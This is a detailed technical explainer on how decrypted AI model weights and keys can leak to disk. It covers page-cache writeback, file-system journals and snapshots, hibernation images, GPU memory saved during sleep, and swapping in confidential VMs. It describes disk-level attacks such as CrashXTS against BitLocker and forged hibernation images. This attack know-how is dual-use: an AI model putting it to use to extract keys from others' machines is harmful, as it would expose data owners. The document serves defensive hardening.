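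PostgreSQL developers raised this problem with kernel developers in 2014 because their database creates large temporary files that they would rather keep off the disk. In *Linux kernel impact on PostgreSQL performance*, one participant said that Windows has a flag for such files, and another replied that O_TMPFILE hides a file without preventing writes. A request to exempt temporary files from the thresholds and the age limit met resistance. One reply called an interface that could keep pages dirty indefinitely "a major hazard", because one program could then stall every other program that writes files. Kernel developers suggested private anonymous memory instead, which the dirty limits do not cover, but warned that the kernel would swap it out if memory ran short. A tmpfs has the same drawback.

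Once the flusher threads have written a file to disk, deleting it only marks its blocks as free. The plaintext stays there until the file system overwrites those blocks, and on an SSD it may last even longer.

### Copies in journals and old blocks

File systems can also hold copies that the user never sees. ext4 keeps a journal, a reserved area of the disk where it records changes before making them, so that it can recover after a crash. According to the Linux kernel documentation, ext4 commits changes to the journal at least every five seconds by default. In the default mode, the journal holds only metadata, such as file sizes and block locations, so this interval is not a deadline for writing file data, unlike the flushers' 30 seconds. Cheng (2023) explained to other ext4 developers that delayed allocation may leave a dirty page unwritten until long after the five-second commit.

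The shorter deadline does apply to new data when delayed allocation is off. ext4 then assigns blocks immediately and, in the default mode, writes the data to disk before it commits the metadata that refers to those blocks. According to the ext4 wiki, the file system turns off delayed allocation when it is almost out of space. A process that decrypts a 140 GB model onto a nearly full disk could trigger this by itself, and plaintext would then reach the disk after about five seconds instead of 30.

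An administrator can also choose ext4's data=journal mode, which writes all file data to the journal first and then to the file's own location. Overwriting or deleting the file does not immediately affect the copy in the journal, which remains until ext4 reuses that space. The journal is usually no bigger than 1 GiB, so it can hold less than 1% of a 140 GB model, but a key file fits easily.

Copy-on-write file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS normally write changed data to a new location and then free the old one. Tools that overwrite a file with zeros before deleting it therefore write the zeros to new blocks and leave the plaintext in the old ones. If somebody took a snapshot while the file held plaintext, the file system keeps the old blocks for as long as the snapshot exists. A decrypted file that existed for only two minutes can stay readable for months if a nightly backup job took a snapshot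 during that time. On all these file systems, dm-crypt also encrypts the extra copies, because it works below the file system and encrypts everything written to disk, including journals, old blocks and snapshots.

### Files that guest and host share

A virtual machine normally has its own virtual disk, and its kernel runs the page cache for the files on it. But a host can share one of its directories with the guest, using virtio-fs or an older protocol called 9p. The guest's kernel then sends file operations to a program on the host, which carries them out on ordinary files in that directory. When the guest saves a decrypted model there, the dirty pages awaiting writeback are in the host's page cache.

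The host's timers and thresholds therefore determine when the data reaches the disk, and the guest cannot see or change them. If the guest deletes the file quickly, the host's kernel may discard the dirty pages before writing them, but the guest cannot confirm this. If the guest is a confidential VM, the plaintext has already left the trusted boundary by then, because the host's program and page cache both hold it.

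The program that serves virtio-fs has a cache option that is easy to mistake for a protection against caching on the host. The manual for Cloud Hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, states that the "never" setting prevents use of the host's page cache. An earlier version of that manual, Boeuf's *How to use virtio-fs*, describes the option as controlling the guest's cache. Documentation for QEMU, which also runs virtual machines, likewise states that "none" forbids the guest, as the file system's client, from caching. Xu (2022), in *What does --cache exactly mean?*, asked the project whether the option governed the host.

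QEMU's account fits the design better. If the guest caches no data, each read and write goes to the host's program, which uses ordinary files that the host's kernel caches by default. Even a setting that bypassed the host's page cache would send the data straight to the host's disk.

To keep plaintext out of a shared directory, the guest must encrypt the data before sending it. dm-crypt cannot encrypt the directory directly, because it works on disks and the guest has only files. fscrypt works only if the file system has built-in support for it. The guest can encrypt with a stacked or FUSE file system, create a disk image as a file in the directory and run dm-crypt on that, or leave the model encrypted in the directory and decrypt it only into its own memory.

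## What a hibernation image contains and who can read it

Hibernation writes nearly all the memory in use to disk at once, while swapping and writeback each write only part of it. The machine can then lose power and later continue from the same point. On a model server, the resulting hibernation image can contain the model key, the decrypted weights and the keys to the server's encrypted disks.

Suspend-to-RAM, or ordinary laptop "sleep", also lets a machine resume where it stopped, but it keeps the memory powered and writes no image.

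| | Swap | Suspend-to-RAM | Hibernation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A shortage of memory | A user or a power setting | A user or a power setting |
| Program memory that goes to disk | Idle anonymous pages | None | Nearly all of it |
| Locked pages and kernel memory | Stay in memory | Stay in memory | Go to disk |
| Power | On | On for memory only | Off |

Linux can also write a hibernation image and then suspend to RAM, according to the kernel documentation's *Swap suspend*. If the power stays on, the machine wakes from memory and doesn't use the image, but the image is still on the disk.

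Servers seldom hibernate, but the documentation describes doing it to move a server's power cables to a new backup battery, or during a power cut when the battery has 30 seconds left. Cloud customers may also want to stop paying for an idle VM without losing its state. Amazon EC2 offers this by saving the VM's memory to its virtual disk. EC2 requires that disk to be encrypted, but the host encrypts it rather than the guest.

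### How Linux writes and restores an image

When somebody requests hibernation, the kernel goes through these steps:

1. It freezes all user programs and some of its own threads. *Linux Hibernation Documentation* (2022) explains that this stops programs from allocating memory, and from changing files in ways that the saved image would not reflect.
2. It frees memory. The kernel copies memory to memory before writing anything to disk, so the image can be at most half the size of the machine's memory. By default the kernel aims for about two-fifths. It drops cached files and swaps out anonymous pages to get there.
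3. It pauses the devices, so that none of them changes memory during the copy.
4. With interrupts turned off, it copies every page still in use.
5. It wakes the devices again, because it needs the disk, and writes the copy to free slots in a swap area. It compresses the data by default. At the end it changes a signature in the swap area's header to show that there is an image to resume from.
6. It turns the power off.

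At the next boot, a fresh kernel checks for the signature. If it finds it, it loads the image into unused memory, pauses the devices and overwrites memory, including its own code and data, with the saved contents. The saved kernel then takes over and resumes the programs.

Any anonymous memory that doesn't fit in the image goes to swap in the second step, so everything ends up on disk. Suppose a server with 256 GiB of memory holds the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and the model and the server's other data take up 138.4 GiB. The default limit on the image is about 102 GiB, so the kernel swaps out about 36 GiB and puts the rest in the image. The whole model is written to disk, compared with about an eighth of it in the earlier example.

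Without compression, writing all this at 2 GB per second would take about 74 seconds. If the battery had only 30 seconds left, the machine would lose power after writing roughly 60 GB. The next boot would find no signature and start normally, leaving the 60 GB on disk.

### Locked pages, disk keys and old images

A program can lock a page to keep it out of swap, but hibernation still has to save that page so the program can continue afterwards. Locking prevents this only if it accidentally makes hibernation fail. That happens when programs have locked more than half of the machine's memory, because locked memory can't be swapped out to make room. A server with 256 GiB of memory could not hibernate with all 130.4 GiB of its weights locked, but one with 512 GiB could, and its image would contain the weights.

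Hibernation also writes kernel memory to disk, so it would have saved the two password copies that Chow and colleagues found in kernel buffers. The kernel also holds the keys to every unlocked dm-crypt disk, and its page cache may hold plaintext from files on those disks. If the swap area is unencrypted, a thief can take the disk keys from the image and decrypt the other partitions. The search for AES key schedules also works on a decompressed image.

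Encrypting the swap area with a key that isn't on the drive protects the image from a thief, but the key must still be available after the machine loses power. Machines that encrypt swap with a random key kept only in memory therefore cannot resume from hibernation.

After a successful resume, the kernel resets the signature and frees the image's slots without overwriting them, as it does with other swap slots. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the data can stay on disk "virtually forever" if the machine doesn't need swap after resuming. An intruder who gains root access years later could still find the model key there, even if the swap area is encrypted.

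### The image encryption that Linux removed

Linux briefly had a way to protect old images. Steinmetz (2005), in *encrypt suspend data for easy wiping*, proposed encrypting the image with a random temporary key for each hibernation. The kernel stored the key in the swap area's header and erased it during resume, which made the whole image unreadable without overwriting gigabytes of data. Machek (2005), in *encrypted swsusp image*, quotes the aim as preventing recovery of "in-kernel keys or mlocked data" after a resume.

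The scheme did not protect a stolen hibernated machine, because the key was stored in plaintext on the same disk as the image. The kernel developers accepted it knowing this, but removed it within months. Wysocki (2006), in *swsusp*, argued that the scheme was only a substitute for zeroing the image after resume, that it did nothing to stop unauthorised reading before then, and that it belonged in user space (ordinary programs outside the kernel).

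This was a fair description, but the removal left the kernel with neither the encryption nor the zeroing. The 2025 documentation for kernel 6.17 still recommends the "Encrypt suspend image" option, which current kernels no longer offer. *remove obsolete swsusp_encrypt* (Machek, 2006) deleted the last trace of it from the configuration menu.

### Lockdown and sealed images

Many Linux distributions disable hibernation on machines that use Secure Boot, the firmware feature that starts only signed software. They do this through lockdown, a kernel mode that prevents even root from altering the running kernel. When a machine resumes, the kernel replaces itself with the image's contents, but it cannot check that it wrote the image. An intruder with root access could therefore write a forged image to swap, restart the machine and gain control of the kernel. Green (2022), a ChromeOS developer, called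 hibernation "one obvious escalation route" for this reason.

Lockdown is meant to protect the kernel from forgery, and it forbids hibernation even if the swap area is encrypted. As a side effect, it keeps hibernation from writing locked pages and disk keys to disk. Administrators who don't use lockdown can turn hibernation off with the boot option `nohibernate`.

Several developers have tried to make hibernation safe enough to allow again. In *Encrypted Hibernation*, Green (2022) required that the image be encrypted under a key that depended on both the machine and the user's password, and that the kernel be able to recognise an image as its own. Green built on an earlier design by Matthew Garrett that used a TPM, a security chip that can "seal" a key and release it only if the chip's registers contain particular values, most of which record what software the machine has started. Garrett's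 design relied on one register that only the kernel was supposed to change.

Green's version encrypted the image in chunks of 16 pages with AES-GCM, a form of AES that also detects changes to the data. Both designs depended on keeping programs away from the special register, but Garrett had found that an attacker could boot a different kernel that left the register open and produce an image that looked genuine. A reviewer of Green's version noticed that root could bypass the kernel and send commands to the chip over its wiring, for example by controlling the individual pins.

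Green then proposed a different arrangement:

- Early in the boot, trusted software has the TPM seal a secret called a seed to a register that nobody can reset without restarting the machine. It then changes the register, so that the TPM will not release the seed again until the next boot.
- The kernel keeps the seed in memory. When it hibernates, it makes a random key for the image and encrypts that key with the seed.
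- At the next boot, the register is back at its initial value. The trusted software obtains the seed from the TPM and gives it to the kernel, which can then decrypt the image.

This works only if the early boot software is trustworthy, which ChromeOS ensures by signing it. Neither Garrett's nor Green's patch series was merged into the main Linux kernel. ChromeOS's hibernation manager, which runs outside the kernel, encrypts the image with a key derived from the user's password and the TPM. In August 2026 Google's automated testing service was examining a new patch for encrypting hibernation snapshots in the kernel, according to syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026).

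### Windows and its hibernation file

Windows saves its image in a file called hiberfil.sys at the top level of the system disk. In *Windows 11 Hibernation on ARM64*, Twinkle, an AI agent run by the security researcher Matt Suiche, reverse-engineered the relevant programs to see how current versions write the file. Like Linux, Windows pauses the devices, stops the other processors, picks out the memory in use and compresses it.

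The hibernation code encrypts only the part of the file belonging to a small isolated kernel that guards certain credentials. The rest holds the memory of the ordinary kernel and all programs, and anyone with the drive can read it unless BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, is on. Twinkle also found that only a checksum protects this second part from changes, so an attacker who can write to an unencrypted disk can forge an image and take over the kernel. The same danger led Linux to forbid hibernation under lockdown.

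Windows does more than Linux to remove an old image. After a resume, it keeps the file's first page and tells the drive it no longer needs the rest. An SSD that honours this request then returns zeros for those areas. A hard disk usually ignores the request, so the image stays there until Windows overwrites it.

Many Windows machines also write this file when their users think they are shutting down. A feature called Fast Startup logs the user out and then hibernates the kernel so that Windows starts faster next time. This image shouldn't contain a model loaded by the user's own program, since logging out closes the program, but it does contain the kernel's keys. Afonin (2026), in *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities*, notes that the keys to a BitLocker disk are in hiberfil.sys if the disk was unlocked at the time.

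### CrashXTS: one damaged block turns encryption off

A flaw that Microsoft fixed in January 2025 shows why the encryption of this file matters. By the time Windows writes the image, it has frozen its ordinary path to the disk, including the driver that encrypts data for BitLocker, so it uses a simpler path intended for saving memory after a crash. A separate driver, dumpfve.sys, encrypts data on this path. Windows loads this driver because its name is in DumpFilters, a list in the registry. The registry is Windows' settings database, and its files are stored on the encrypted disk.

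BitLocker encrypts data with AES in a mode called XTS, which handles each 16-byte block separately and doesn't check whether anyone has altered it. If an attacker without the key changes a single bit of an encrypted block, all 16 bytes decrypt to random values that the attacker can't choose, and the neighbouring blocks remain intact.

The security researcher Maxim Suhanov used this to attack the list. *Unlocking BitLocker* (hackyboiz, 2026) explains that his attack, named CrashXTS, destroyed the block that tells Windows where to find DumpFilters. Windows then found no list, did not load the encrypting driver, and wrote the hibernation image in plaintext.

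The attacker first has to find the block on an encrypted disk. Windows adds a temporary entry next to DumpFilters after a crash, so a few blocks nearby change in a known pattern. The attacker can compare copies of the disk from before and after a crash to find that pattern, which narrows the search to a few dozen blocks, and then damage those one at a time. hackyboiz compared the raw disk before and after the attack and found the image's readable header where there had been ciphertext. The layout differs between machines, so the attack is hard to automate.

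The plaintext image includes the BitLocker key, which decrypts everything else on the disk. The attacker may not need to log in. On many machines the TPM unlocks the disk without a password, so anyone who turns the machine on can reach the login screen. Afonin points out that shutting down from there writes a new hiberfil.sys.

Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw (CVE-2025-21210) 4.2 out of 10 for severity, because an attacker needs repeated physical access to the disk and information specific to the machine. Afonin thinks an attacker would typically need another exploit to gain write access to the volume. Microsoft's description fits the attack better, because anyone who removes the drive can change its ciphertext.

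Daily Security Review's *Windows BitLocker Vulnerability (CVE-2025-21210) Exploited in Randomization Attack* reports that BitLocker's main driver now checks whether dumpfve.sys is in the list. If it isn't, Windows crashes during startup instead of running without the protection. The fix prevents this attack, but an attacker can still damage other blocks undetected. According to hackyboiz, an integrity check on every sector would take up space and reduce speed, and a single damaged sector might make the whole disk unusable.

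### BitLocker attacks in 2026

A hibernation image on a BitLocker disk is only as safe as BitLocker, and researchers published several ways around BitLocker in 2026. RAM Leak, published in May, is the closest to CrashXTS. It makes the Windows boot program unlock the disk and load a chosen file into memory, where the attacker can copy it. Afonin names hiberfil.sys as an obvious choice because it contains the disk's keys and is compressed enough to fit in memory. Microsoft classed the report as low priority and is not fixing the flaw.

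Other attacks open the disk or the running system directly. With YellowKey, published on 12 May, an attacker with a USB stick and about a minute at the machine could open a command prompt with full access to the disk, according to LevelBlue. Microsoft fixed it in June, according to *Windows 11’s June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (Okemwa, 2026). Two days after that report, *Nightmare-Eclipse Drops Another BitLocker Bypass After YellowKey Patch* (Harper, 2026) described a new bypass by the same pseudonymous researcher. In November, *New Windows 11 lock screen zero-day unlocks BitLocker-protected PCs* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a way to run programs from the lock screen. Microsoft had not fixed that flaw by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Windows FastUnlock Lock-Screen Bypass*.

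Most of these attacks depend on the TPM releasing the disk key to anyone who turns the machine on. Afonin recommends requiring a PIN at startup, which defeats RAM Leak and most other attacks on a machine that is off. The PIN doesn't help once the machine is running and unlocked.

### Images that a hypervisor or another program saves

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and write its memory to a file on the host without the guest's help, either to resume the VM later or to keep a snapshot that an administrator can restore. Lockdown and nohibernate in the guest do not prevent this, and locked pages and encrypted swap do not keep secrets out of the file.

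Such a file can contain more than a hibernation image. A guest's kernel leaves out free pages when it hibernates, but the hypervisor often has no record of which pages are free, so it saves them too. Those pages may still hold keys if a program released the memory without clearing it. The file is in the host's storage, where the operator can copy it or keep it for months, and the guest cannot delete it. A confidential VM is an exception, since the host cannot read its private memory.

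Some services routinely take memory snapshots to avoid slow starts. Amazon's SnapStart, for example, saves a program's memory after it has initialised and starts later copies from the snapshot. Model servers could benefit from this because loading a large model can take minutes, but a snapshot taken after loading contains the decrypted weights.

A process checkpoint saves the memory of a single program or container, much as hibernation does for the whole machine. On Linux, the tool CRIU freezes the program, writes its memory and other state to files, and can later restart it from them, possibly on another machine. Container software such as Podman and Kubernetes can use CRIU. The checkpoint leaves out the kernel's disk keys and unchanged file-backed pages, but it includes the program's heap, even the parts locked to keep them out of swap. CRIU writes ordinary files, so the kernel's flusher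 threads put them on disk within about half a minute, and anyone who receives a copy can search it for the model key.

A core dump, the file that Linux can save when a program crashes, holds much of the same memory as a hibernation image. A program can exclude chosen pages from core dumps, but this doesn't keep them out of the hibernation image.

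## GPU memory saved to disk during sleep and hibernation

Once a model server has copied its weights to the GPU, it can free the copy in main memory, but the weights may still reach the disk later. A GPU's memory loses its contents when the machine cuts the power. *How I helped fix sleep-wake hangs on Linux with AMD GPUs*, a Linux user's account of a bug hunt, explains that this happens during hibernation and, on many desktops, during ordinary sleep. The GPU's driver therefore has to copy the contents elsewhere first. AMD's driver copies them to main memory, from which they can go to swap or into the hibernation image. NVIDIA's driver can write them to a file.

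### AMD's route through main memory

Even ordinary sleep can cause swapping on a machine with an AMD GPU. The driver needs enough free main memory to hold everything it saves from the GPU. For years it tried to allocate that memory after the kernel had disabled swap, so machines with little free memory ran out and crashed. A fix planned for Linux 6.14 made the driver copy the data earlier, while the kernel could still make room by swapping out other programs' pages. Wysocki (2025), in *PM: Restrict swap use to later in the suspend sequence*, accepted a related change for Linux 6.16, which keeps swap available until every driver has prepared for sleep. As a result, putting the machine to sleep can write an idle page containing a model key to disk.

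An older workaround called memreserver caused this swapping on purpose. Just before sleep, it filled and locked an area of main memory one gigabyte larger than the data on the GPU. It then exited, leaving that area free for the driver.

Hibernation takes more memory than sleep because the kernel copies main memory before writing it to disk. Zhang (2025), in *reduce system memory requirement for hibernation*, described a server on which hibernation failed. The server had 2 TB of main memory and eight GPUs with 192 GB each, a total of 1,536 GB of GPU memory. Tom's Hardware's *Massive VRAM pools on AMD Instinct accelerators drown Linux's hibernation process* identifies the GPUs as Instinct cards, which AMD makes for data centres. The driver copied the GPUs' memory into main memory, and the kernel then tried to copy it again for the hibernation image. In the worst case, the two copies needed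 about 3 TB.

Zhang, who works at AMD, wrote five patches that changed the procedure:

1. The driver copies the GPUs' memory into buffers in main memory, as before.
2. It moves the data from those buffers to shared memory, the kernel mechanism behind tmpfs. Linux can swap out shared memory but not the driver's own buffers. The driver patch does this only for hibernation and not for sleep.
3. The kernel swaps out as much of the shared memory as it can.
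4. It copies the rest into the hibernation image and writes the image to disk.

The third step is incomplete. Zhang (2025) wrote in *PM: hibernate: shrink shmem pages* that the patch "can only flush and free about half shmem pages" (shmem is the kernel's name for shared memory). On the server above, about 768 GB would go to swap and another 768 GB into the image. An image can be at most half the size of main memory, which limits it to about 1 TB here, so the 768 GB fits if everything else in memory takes up less than roughly 250 GB. The GPUs' entire contents still end up on disk, and the swap area needs about 1.5 TB for them before compression.

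The patches also stop the kernel from waking the GPUs after it makes the hibernation image. Saving the image requires only the disk, but the kernel used to load the GPUs' data back anyway, which took 50 minutes with eight GPUs. The server still has to load that data when it resumes.

Limonciello (2025), replying in the same thread, applied all five patches on 10 July. greg k-h (2025), who maintains the stable kernel releases, later circulated a correction to one of them marked for Linux 6.17 onwards, which shows that the patches are in 6.17. The correction was for machines that write a hibernation image and then sleep, which do need the GPU to wake in between. Laptops use the same code, and *don't leave bulk_move cursor dangling for unevictable resources* (2026) fixes a crash on a Framework 13 laptop that occurred after the driver had swapped out a graphics buffer during hibernation.

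Before these patches, the server's weights stayed off the disk only because hibernation failed.

### NVIDIA's temporary file

According to NVIDIA's manual for its 2026 Linux drivers, the driver can save GPU memory to an unnamed temporary file. It creates this file in /tmp unless the administrator sets another directory with `NVreg_TemporaryFilePath`. It does this for sleep as well as hibernation, so a workstation can write a whole model to disk when it goes to sleep.

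NVIDIA advises allowing space for the total memory of all the machine's GPUs plus 5%, which comes to 672 GB for a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. On many systems /tmp is a tmpfs, which may be too small, and NVIDIA recommends other kinds of file system for the best performance. The file therefore usually goes on a disk. Even a file in a tmpfs can reach the disk, because its pages can be written to swap or the hibernation image.

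The driver writes the file through the page cache, so a small file could stay in memory during a short sleep. But with a 140 GB model on the 256 GiB machine from the earlier example, the flushers would start writing to disk long before the driver finished saving.

Whether NVIDIA's driver saves GPU memory automatically depends on its version and settings. The driver's kernel modules come in two forms, open and proprietary. According to NVIDIA's *Highlights since R595 Beta Release, 595.45.04*, the open modules save GPU memory automatically if `NVreg_UseKernelSuspendNotifiers` is set to 1. Otherwise, a system tool has to notify the driver before each sleep. NVIDIA's installer sets up services that do this on machines with systemd, the usual Linux service manager. The proprietary modules also need `NVreg_PreserveVideoMemoryAllocations=1` to save everything.

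Automatic saving is becoming more common. The open modules could not preserve GPU memory in version 550. The Linux distribution NixOS turns on automatic saving by default for these modules from version 595, according to MyNixOS's *hardware.nvidia.powerManagement.kernelSuspendNotifier*. Current AI servers can use it too, because NVIDIA requires the open modules on its Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms.

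If nothing saves the GPU's memory, its contents are lost and programs may crash when the system wakes. But this keeps the weights off the disk, and the server can reload the encrypted model.

Some machines can instead keep the GPU's memory powered during a light form of sleep. By default, the driver then copies the memory's contents to main memory only if they total less than 256 MB, so a large language model stays on the GPU. This doesn't work for hibernation, which turns the power off completely.

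### Who can read the unnamed file

Ubuntu's developers turned on saving GPU memory to a file because some programs' windows were corrupted after sleep. They discuss the risk in a bug report that Tom D. (2020) opened, *Screen freeze or corrupted/missing textures when switching users*. They believe other processes cannot interfere with the saved data because the file has no name and only the driver has it open.

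The file that holds the saved GPU memory has no name, so ordinary programs can open it only through a process that already has it open. But its data occupies normal disk blocks. An intruder with root access can read those blocks directly from the disk device, and a host operator can read them from a copy of a virtual disk. A thief who takes the drive while the machine is asleep may also recover the file's data in the right order. The ext4 file system keeps a list of nameless files so that it can remove them after a crash, and a forensic tool can use that list to find them.

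After waking, the driver restores the GPU's memory and closes the file, but the data stays in the freed blocks, as with any deleted file.

The driver does not encrypt the file, so the file is encrypted only if the chosen directory is. Encrypting the swap area protects the hibernation image but not a file in /tmp on another partition. If the chosen directory doesn't exist when the machine goes to sleep, the driver logs an error and uses /tmp instead. If the directory exists but the encrypted volume isn't mounted there, the driver writes to the disk underneath without any error.

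### GPU memory and swap in normal running

Even on a server that never sleeps, model weights can move from the GPU to swap, depending on how the program allocated their memory.

| Kind of memory | What happens when the GPU runs out | Can Linux swap the data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NVIDIA allocation | New allocations fail | No |
| NVIDIA managed memory | The driver moves data to main memory it has reserved | No, but the kernel may swap out other pages to make room |
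| Program memory that the GPU also uses | The driver moves pages back to main memory | Yes |
| GPU memory that Linux treats as system RAM | The kernel can move or evict pages | Yes |
| AMD graphics buffer | The driver moves it to main memory, and sometimes on to shared memory | Yes, from shared memory |

Managed memory lets a program use more memory than the GPU has. When the GPU is full, NVIDIA's driver moves the region that it brought in longest ago to main memory, even if the GPU is still using it. The driver allocates this main memory itself, and Linux doesn't swap out such allocations. But if the driver moves 40 GB of weights back to main memory that is already full, the kernel has to free 40 GB of other pages, and it is likely to swap out the idle page that holds the model key.

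Heterogeneous memory management (HMM) lets a GPU use memory that a program allocated normally. *Bug 1226116*, an openSUSE report about NVIDIA's open driver, describes how pages move to or from the GPU when a program accesses them. Once a page is back in main memory, the kernel can write it to swap like any other anonymous page.

Grace Hopper combines a processor and a GPU that can share page tables. On these machines, NVIDIA's driver can add the GPU's memory to Linux as system RAM, in a zone whose pages the kernel may move. The kernel should then be able to evict an anonymous page directly from GPU memory to swap.

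AMD's driver can move one program's buffers from GPU memory to main memory when another program needs the space. If these buffers take up more than about half of main memory, the kernel's graphics memory manager moves some of them to shared memory, which the kernel can swap to disk. The hibernation patch in Zhang (2025), *drm/ttm*, repeatedly calls the routine that moves buffers to shared memory until none are left to move.

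A server that keeps its whole model in ordinary NVIDIA allocations avoids these routes. Swapping is then mainly a risk during loading, when the decrypted weights are still in main memory.

### What confidential mode changes

Programs can still use managed memory in NVIDIA's confidential mode. According to a reply in *UVM in confidential computing mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a program can still use more memory than the GPU has, and the driver handles the encryption transparently. *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, another thread there, adds that managed memory takes the usual encrypted route through a bounce buffer.

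When weights move back from the GPU, NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential VM decrypts them into private memory. If the program allocated that memory in the normal way, the guest's kernel can write the decrypted pages to swap.

Confidential mode may make such transfers more common. Programs often request pinned memory, which stays at a fixed place in main memory so that devices can reach it quickly. In confidential mode they get managed memory instead, which the driver can move. Yang and Jog (2026) also note in *LÆGIS* that confidential GPUs have far less memory than the processors they work with. Managed memory lets a larger model run on such a GPU but slows it considerably.

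Confidential computing requires NVIDIA's open modules, which can now save GPU memory automatically. The chapter on sleep in NVIDIA's manual lists no exception for confidential mode, although this doesn't prove that a GPU in that mode can sleep. Anyone who builds a guest image should at least check where the temporary file would be saved.

### Checkpoints of GPU programs

CRIU can also include GPU memory in its process checkpoints, with help from GPU vendors' software. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint utility pauses the program's GPU work, copies its GPU memory into main memory and releases the GPU, so that CRIU can save the copy with the rest of the program. AMD provides a CRIU plugin for its GPUs.

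Operators of AI servers can use checkpoints to move a long job to another machine, or to give another customer the GPU while a model is idle. For a server running the 70-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint would include all 140 GB of weights, even if the server had already freed its copy in main memory.

### How likely an AI server is to hibernate

Large AI servers probably hibernate very rarely. Writing 1,536 GB at 2 GB per second takes about 13 minutes, and restoring it could take about 50 minutes if Zhang's figure is typical. Reading a 140 GB encrypted model at the same speed takes 70 seconds, so restarting the server is usually quicker. Until Linux 6.17, AMD servers like the one Zhang described could not hibernate when their GPU memory was full. The patches suggest that somebody wanted to do this, but Zhang doesn't say why or how many customers asked for it.

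Workstations are more exposed because developers test models on them with the same drivers, and many desktop systems go to sleep automatically when idle. Lockdown and the `nohibernate` option don't prevent this, because they block only hibernation, and NVIDIA's driver can also write its file during sleep. On a machine with systemd, an administrator can disable both sleep and hibernation by masking `sleep.target`, which every form of sleep started through systemd depends on.

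## What a confidential VM exposes when it writes to disk

Two kernels manage a confidential VM's memory. The guest's kernel decides which pages its programs keep in memory, and the host's kernel decides how much physical memory the VM gets. Either can run short and move pages to disk, and engineers call both cases swapping. When the guest swaps out a page that holds a model key, the host receives the key in plaintext unless software in the guest encrypted the page first. The host can store only ciphertext when it swaps out the guest's private memory itself.

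Guests swap routinely. Linux hosts currently don't page out private memory at all, although AMD's processors offer a way to do it.

### One page on its way to the host's disk

Each memory page of a confidential VM is either private or shared. On AMD processors, the guest chooses with a bit in its page table, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*. The processor encrypts the page with the VM's own key if the bit is 1, and the host can read the page if it is 0. The host's virtual disks and network cards can't use private pages, so Linux guests copy data for these devices through a bounce buffer made of shared pages.

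Suppose the guest runs short of memory and its kernel picks the page that holds the model key:

1. The guest's kernel reserves a swap slot and passes the page to the disk driver. The page is still private.
2. The kernel copies the page into the bounce buffer. The processor decrypts the data as it reads the private page, and doesn't encrypt it with the VM's key again when it writes the shared one.
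3. The driver puts the buffer's address in a queue that the host can read, and notifies the host.
4. A program on the host reads the 4 KiB and writes them to the file or network volume behind the virtual disk. The host's page cache may keep another copy.
5. The host reports that the write is complete, and the guest's kernel reuses the memory.

The host can read the key once the kernel has copied the page into the bounce buffer, so the guest has to encrypt the page first. If the swap area is on a dm-crypt volume, dm-crypt writes an encrypted copy of the page to a second private page, and the kernel copies the encrypted page into the bounce buffer. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) assigns responsibility for this encryption to the guest.

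A host operator can collect far more from an unencrypted swap area than a thief can, because the host handles every write and can log them all, while a thief gets only what the slots hold at the time of the theft. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the log could contain about an eighth of the weights after the first round of swapping, and more after each later round. Wiping the swap area afterwards doesn't remove anything from the host's log. The host can also tell which part of the disk to watch, because a Linux swap area starts with a header in a published format.

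The host may also be able to cause the shortage. Many VMs run a balloon driver, which hands memory back to the host on request. A malicious host could request several gigabytes just after the server has loaded its model, and the guest's kernel would then look for idle pages to evict, probably including the one with the key. Reshetova and Bilbao list memory among the resources that the host may deny a guest at any time, and place such denial outside their threat model. That is reasonable if the only harm is a slow or crashed VM, but in a guest with unencrypted swap, denying memory can also expose the key. Leaving the balloon driver out of the guest image prevents this attack, but an ordinary shortage could still expose the key.

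### What trusted devices change

Bounce buffers are slow as well as exposed. Misono and colleagues measured a drop of up to 60% in a heavy network test. Newer processors let a VM use some devices without bounce buffers, through the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) standard. AMD's implementation is SEV-TIO, and Intel's is TDX Connect. The device proves its identity to the guest through attestation, and an encrypted link connects it to the VM. If the guest accepts the device, the device can read and write private memory directly.

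*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* notes that a guest using SEV-TIO no longer strictly needs to encrypt secrets in software before sending them to a device. This holds for a GPU, but a disk keeps the data after the power goes off. If the guest swaps to a trusted SSD without first encrypting the page in software, the host can't read the page in transit, but the SSD receives plaintext. Once the VM ends, the host gets the drive back with whatever the guest left on it. Many SSDs encrypt their contents internally, but they normally decrypt the data for whoever is using the drive.

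Most cloud disks are not devices of this kind. A program on the host may emulate the disk, or a network card may forward the data to storage elsewhere in the data centre. Even a trusted network card protects the page only as far as the card itself, so the guest still needs to encrypt its swap.

### Why a host can't simply swap private memory

Linux developers discussed swapping by the host in a September 2021 mailing-list thread, *fd-based approach for supporting KVM guest private memory*. KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Lutomirski (2021) wrote that a host cannot swap out a TDX guest's pages. If the host runs out of memory, its only option is to kill the whole VM and reclaim all the memory the VM was using.

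James Bottomley replied that SEV-ES, AMD's predecessor to SEV-SNP, had much the same limitation. A host could read an encrypted page and write it to disk, but the page would decrypt correctly only if it returned to the same physical address. The processor uses the address as an input to the encryption, so identical data at two addresses produces different ciphertext. Linux's swap code puts a returning page wherever there is free memory, and if that is a different address, the guest would read random bytes.

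On SEV-SNP, the host can't get a guest to accept old ciphertext, even at its original address. The processor keeps a table that records who owns each page of memory, and it blocks the host from writing to a page that belongs to a guest. The host can take the page back, fill it with the old ciphertext and reassign it, but this clears a mark that only the guest can restore, so the guest gets an exception when it accesses the page. According to AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP, these checks are meant to ensure that if a guest can read a private page, it always finds what it last wrote there, even if the host has swapped the page to disk in the meantime.

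Bottomley suggested that the guest encrypt its own pages, so that the host could decide when to swap them without ever receiving plaintext. When the host needed memory, a driver in the guest would encrypt a page with a key that only the guest had and put the result in shared memory, where the host could read it and write it to disk. To restore the page, the host would return the ciphertext, and the guest would decrypt it into private memory.

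Lendacky (2021), who works at AMD, pointed out six days later that AMD's firmware already had commands for swapping pages out and in, but Linux didn't use them. To do so, Linux would first need the changes planned for live migration (moving a running VM to another machine), so that the kernel could recognise a private page and call the firmware.

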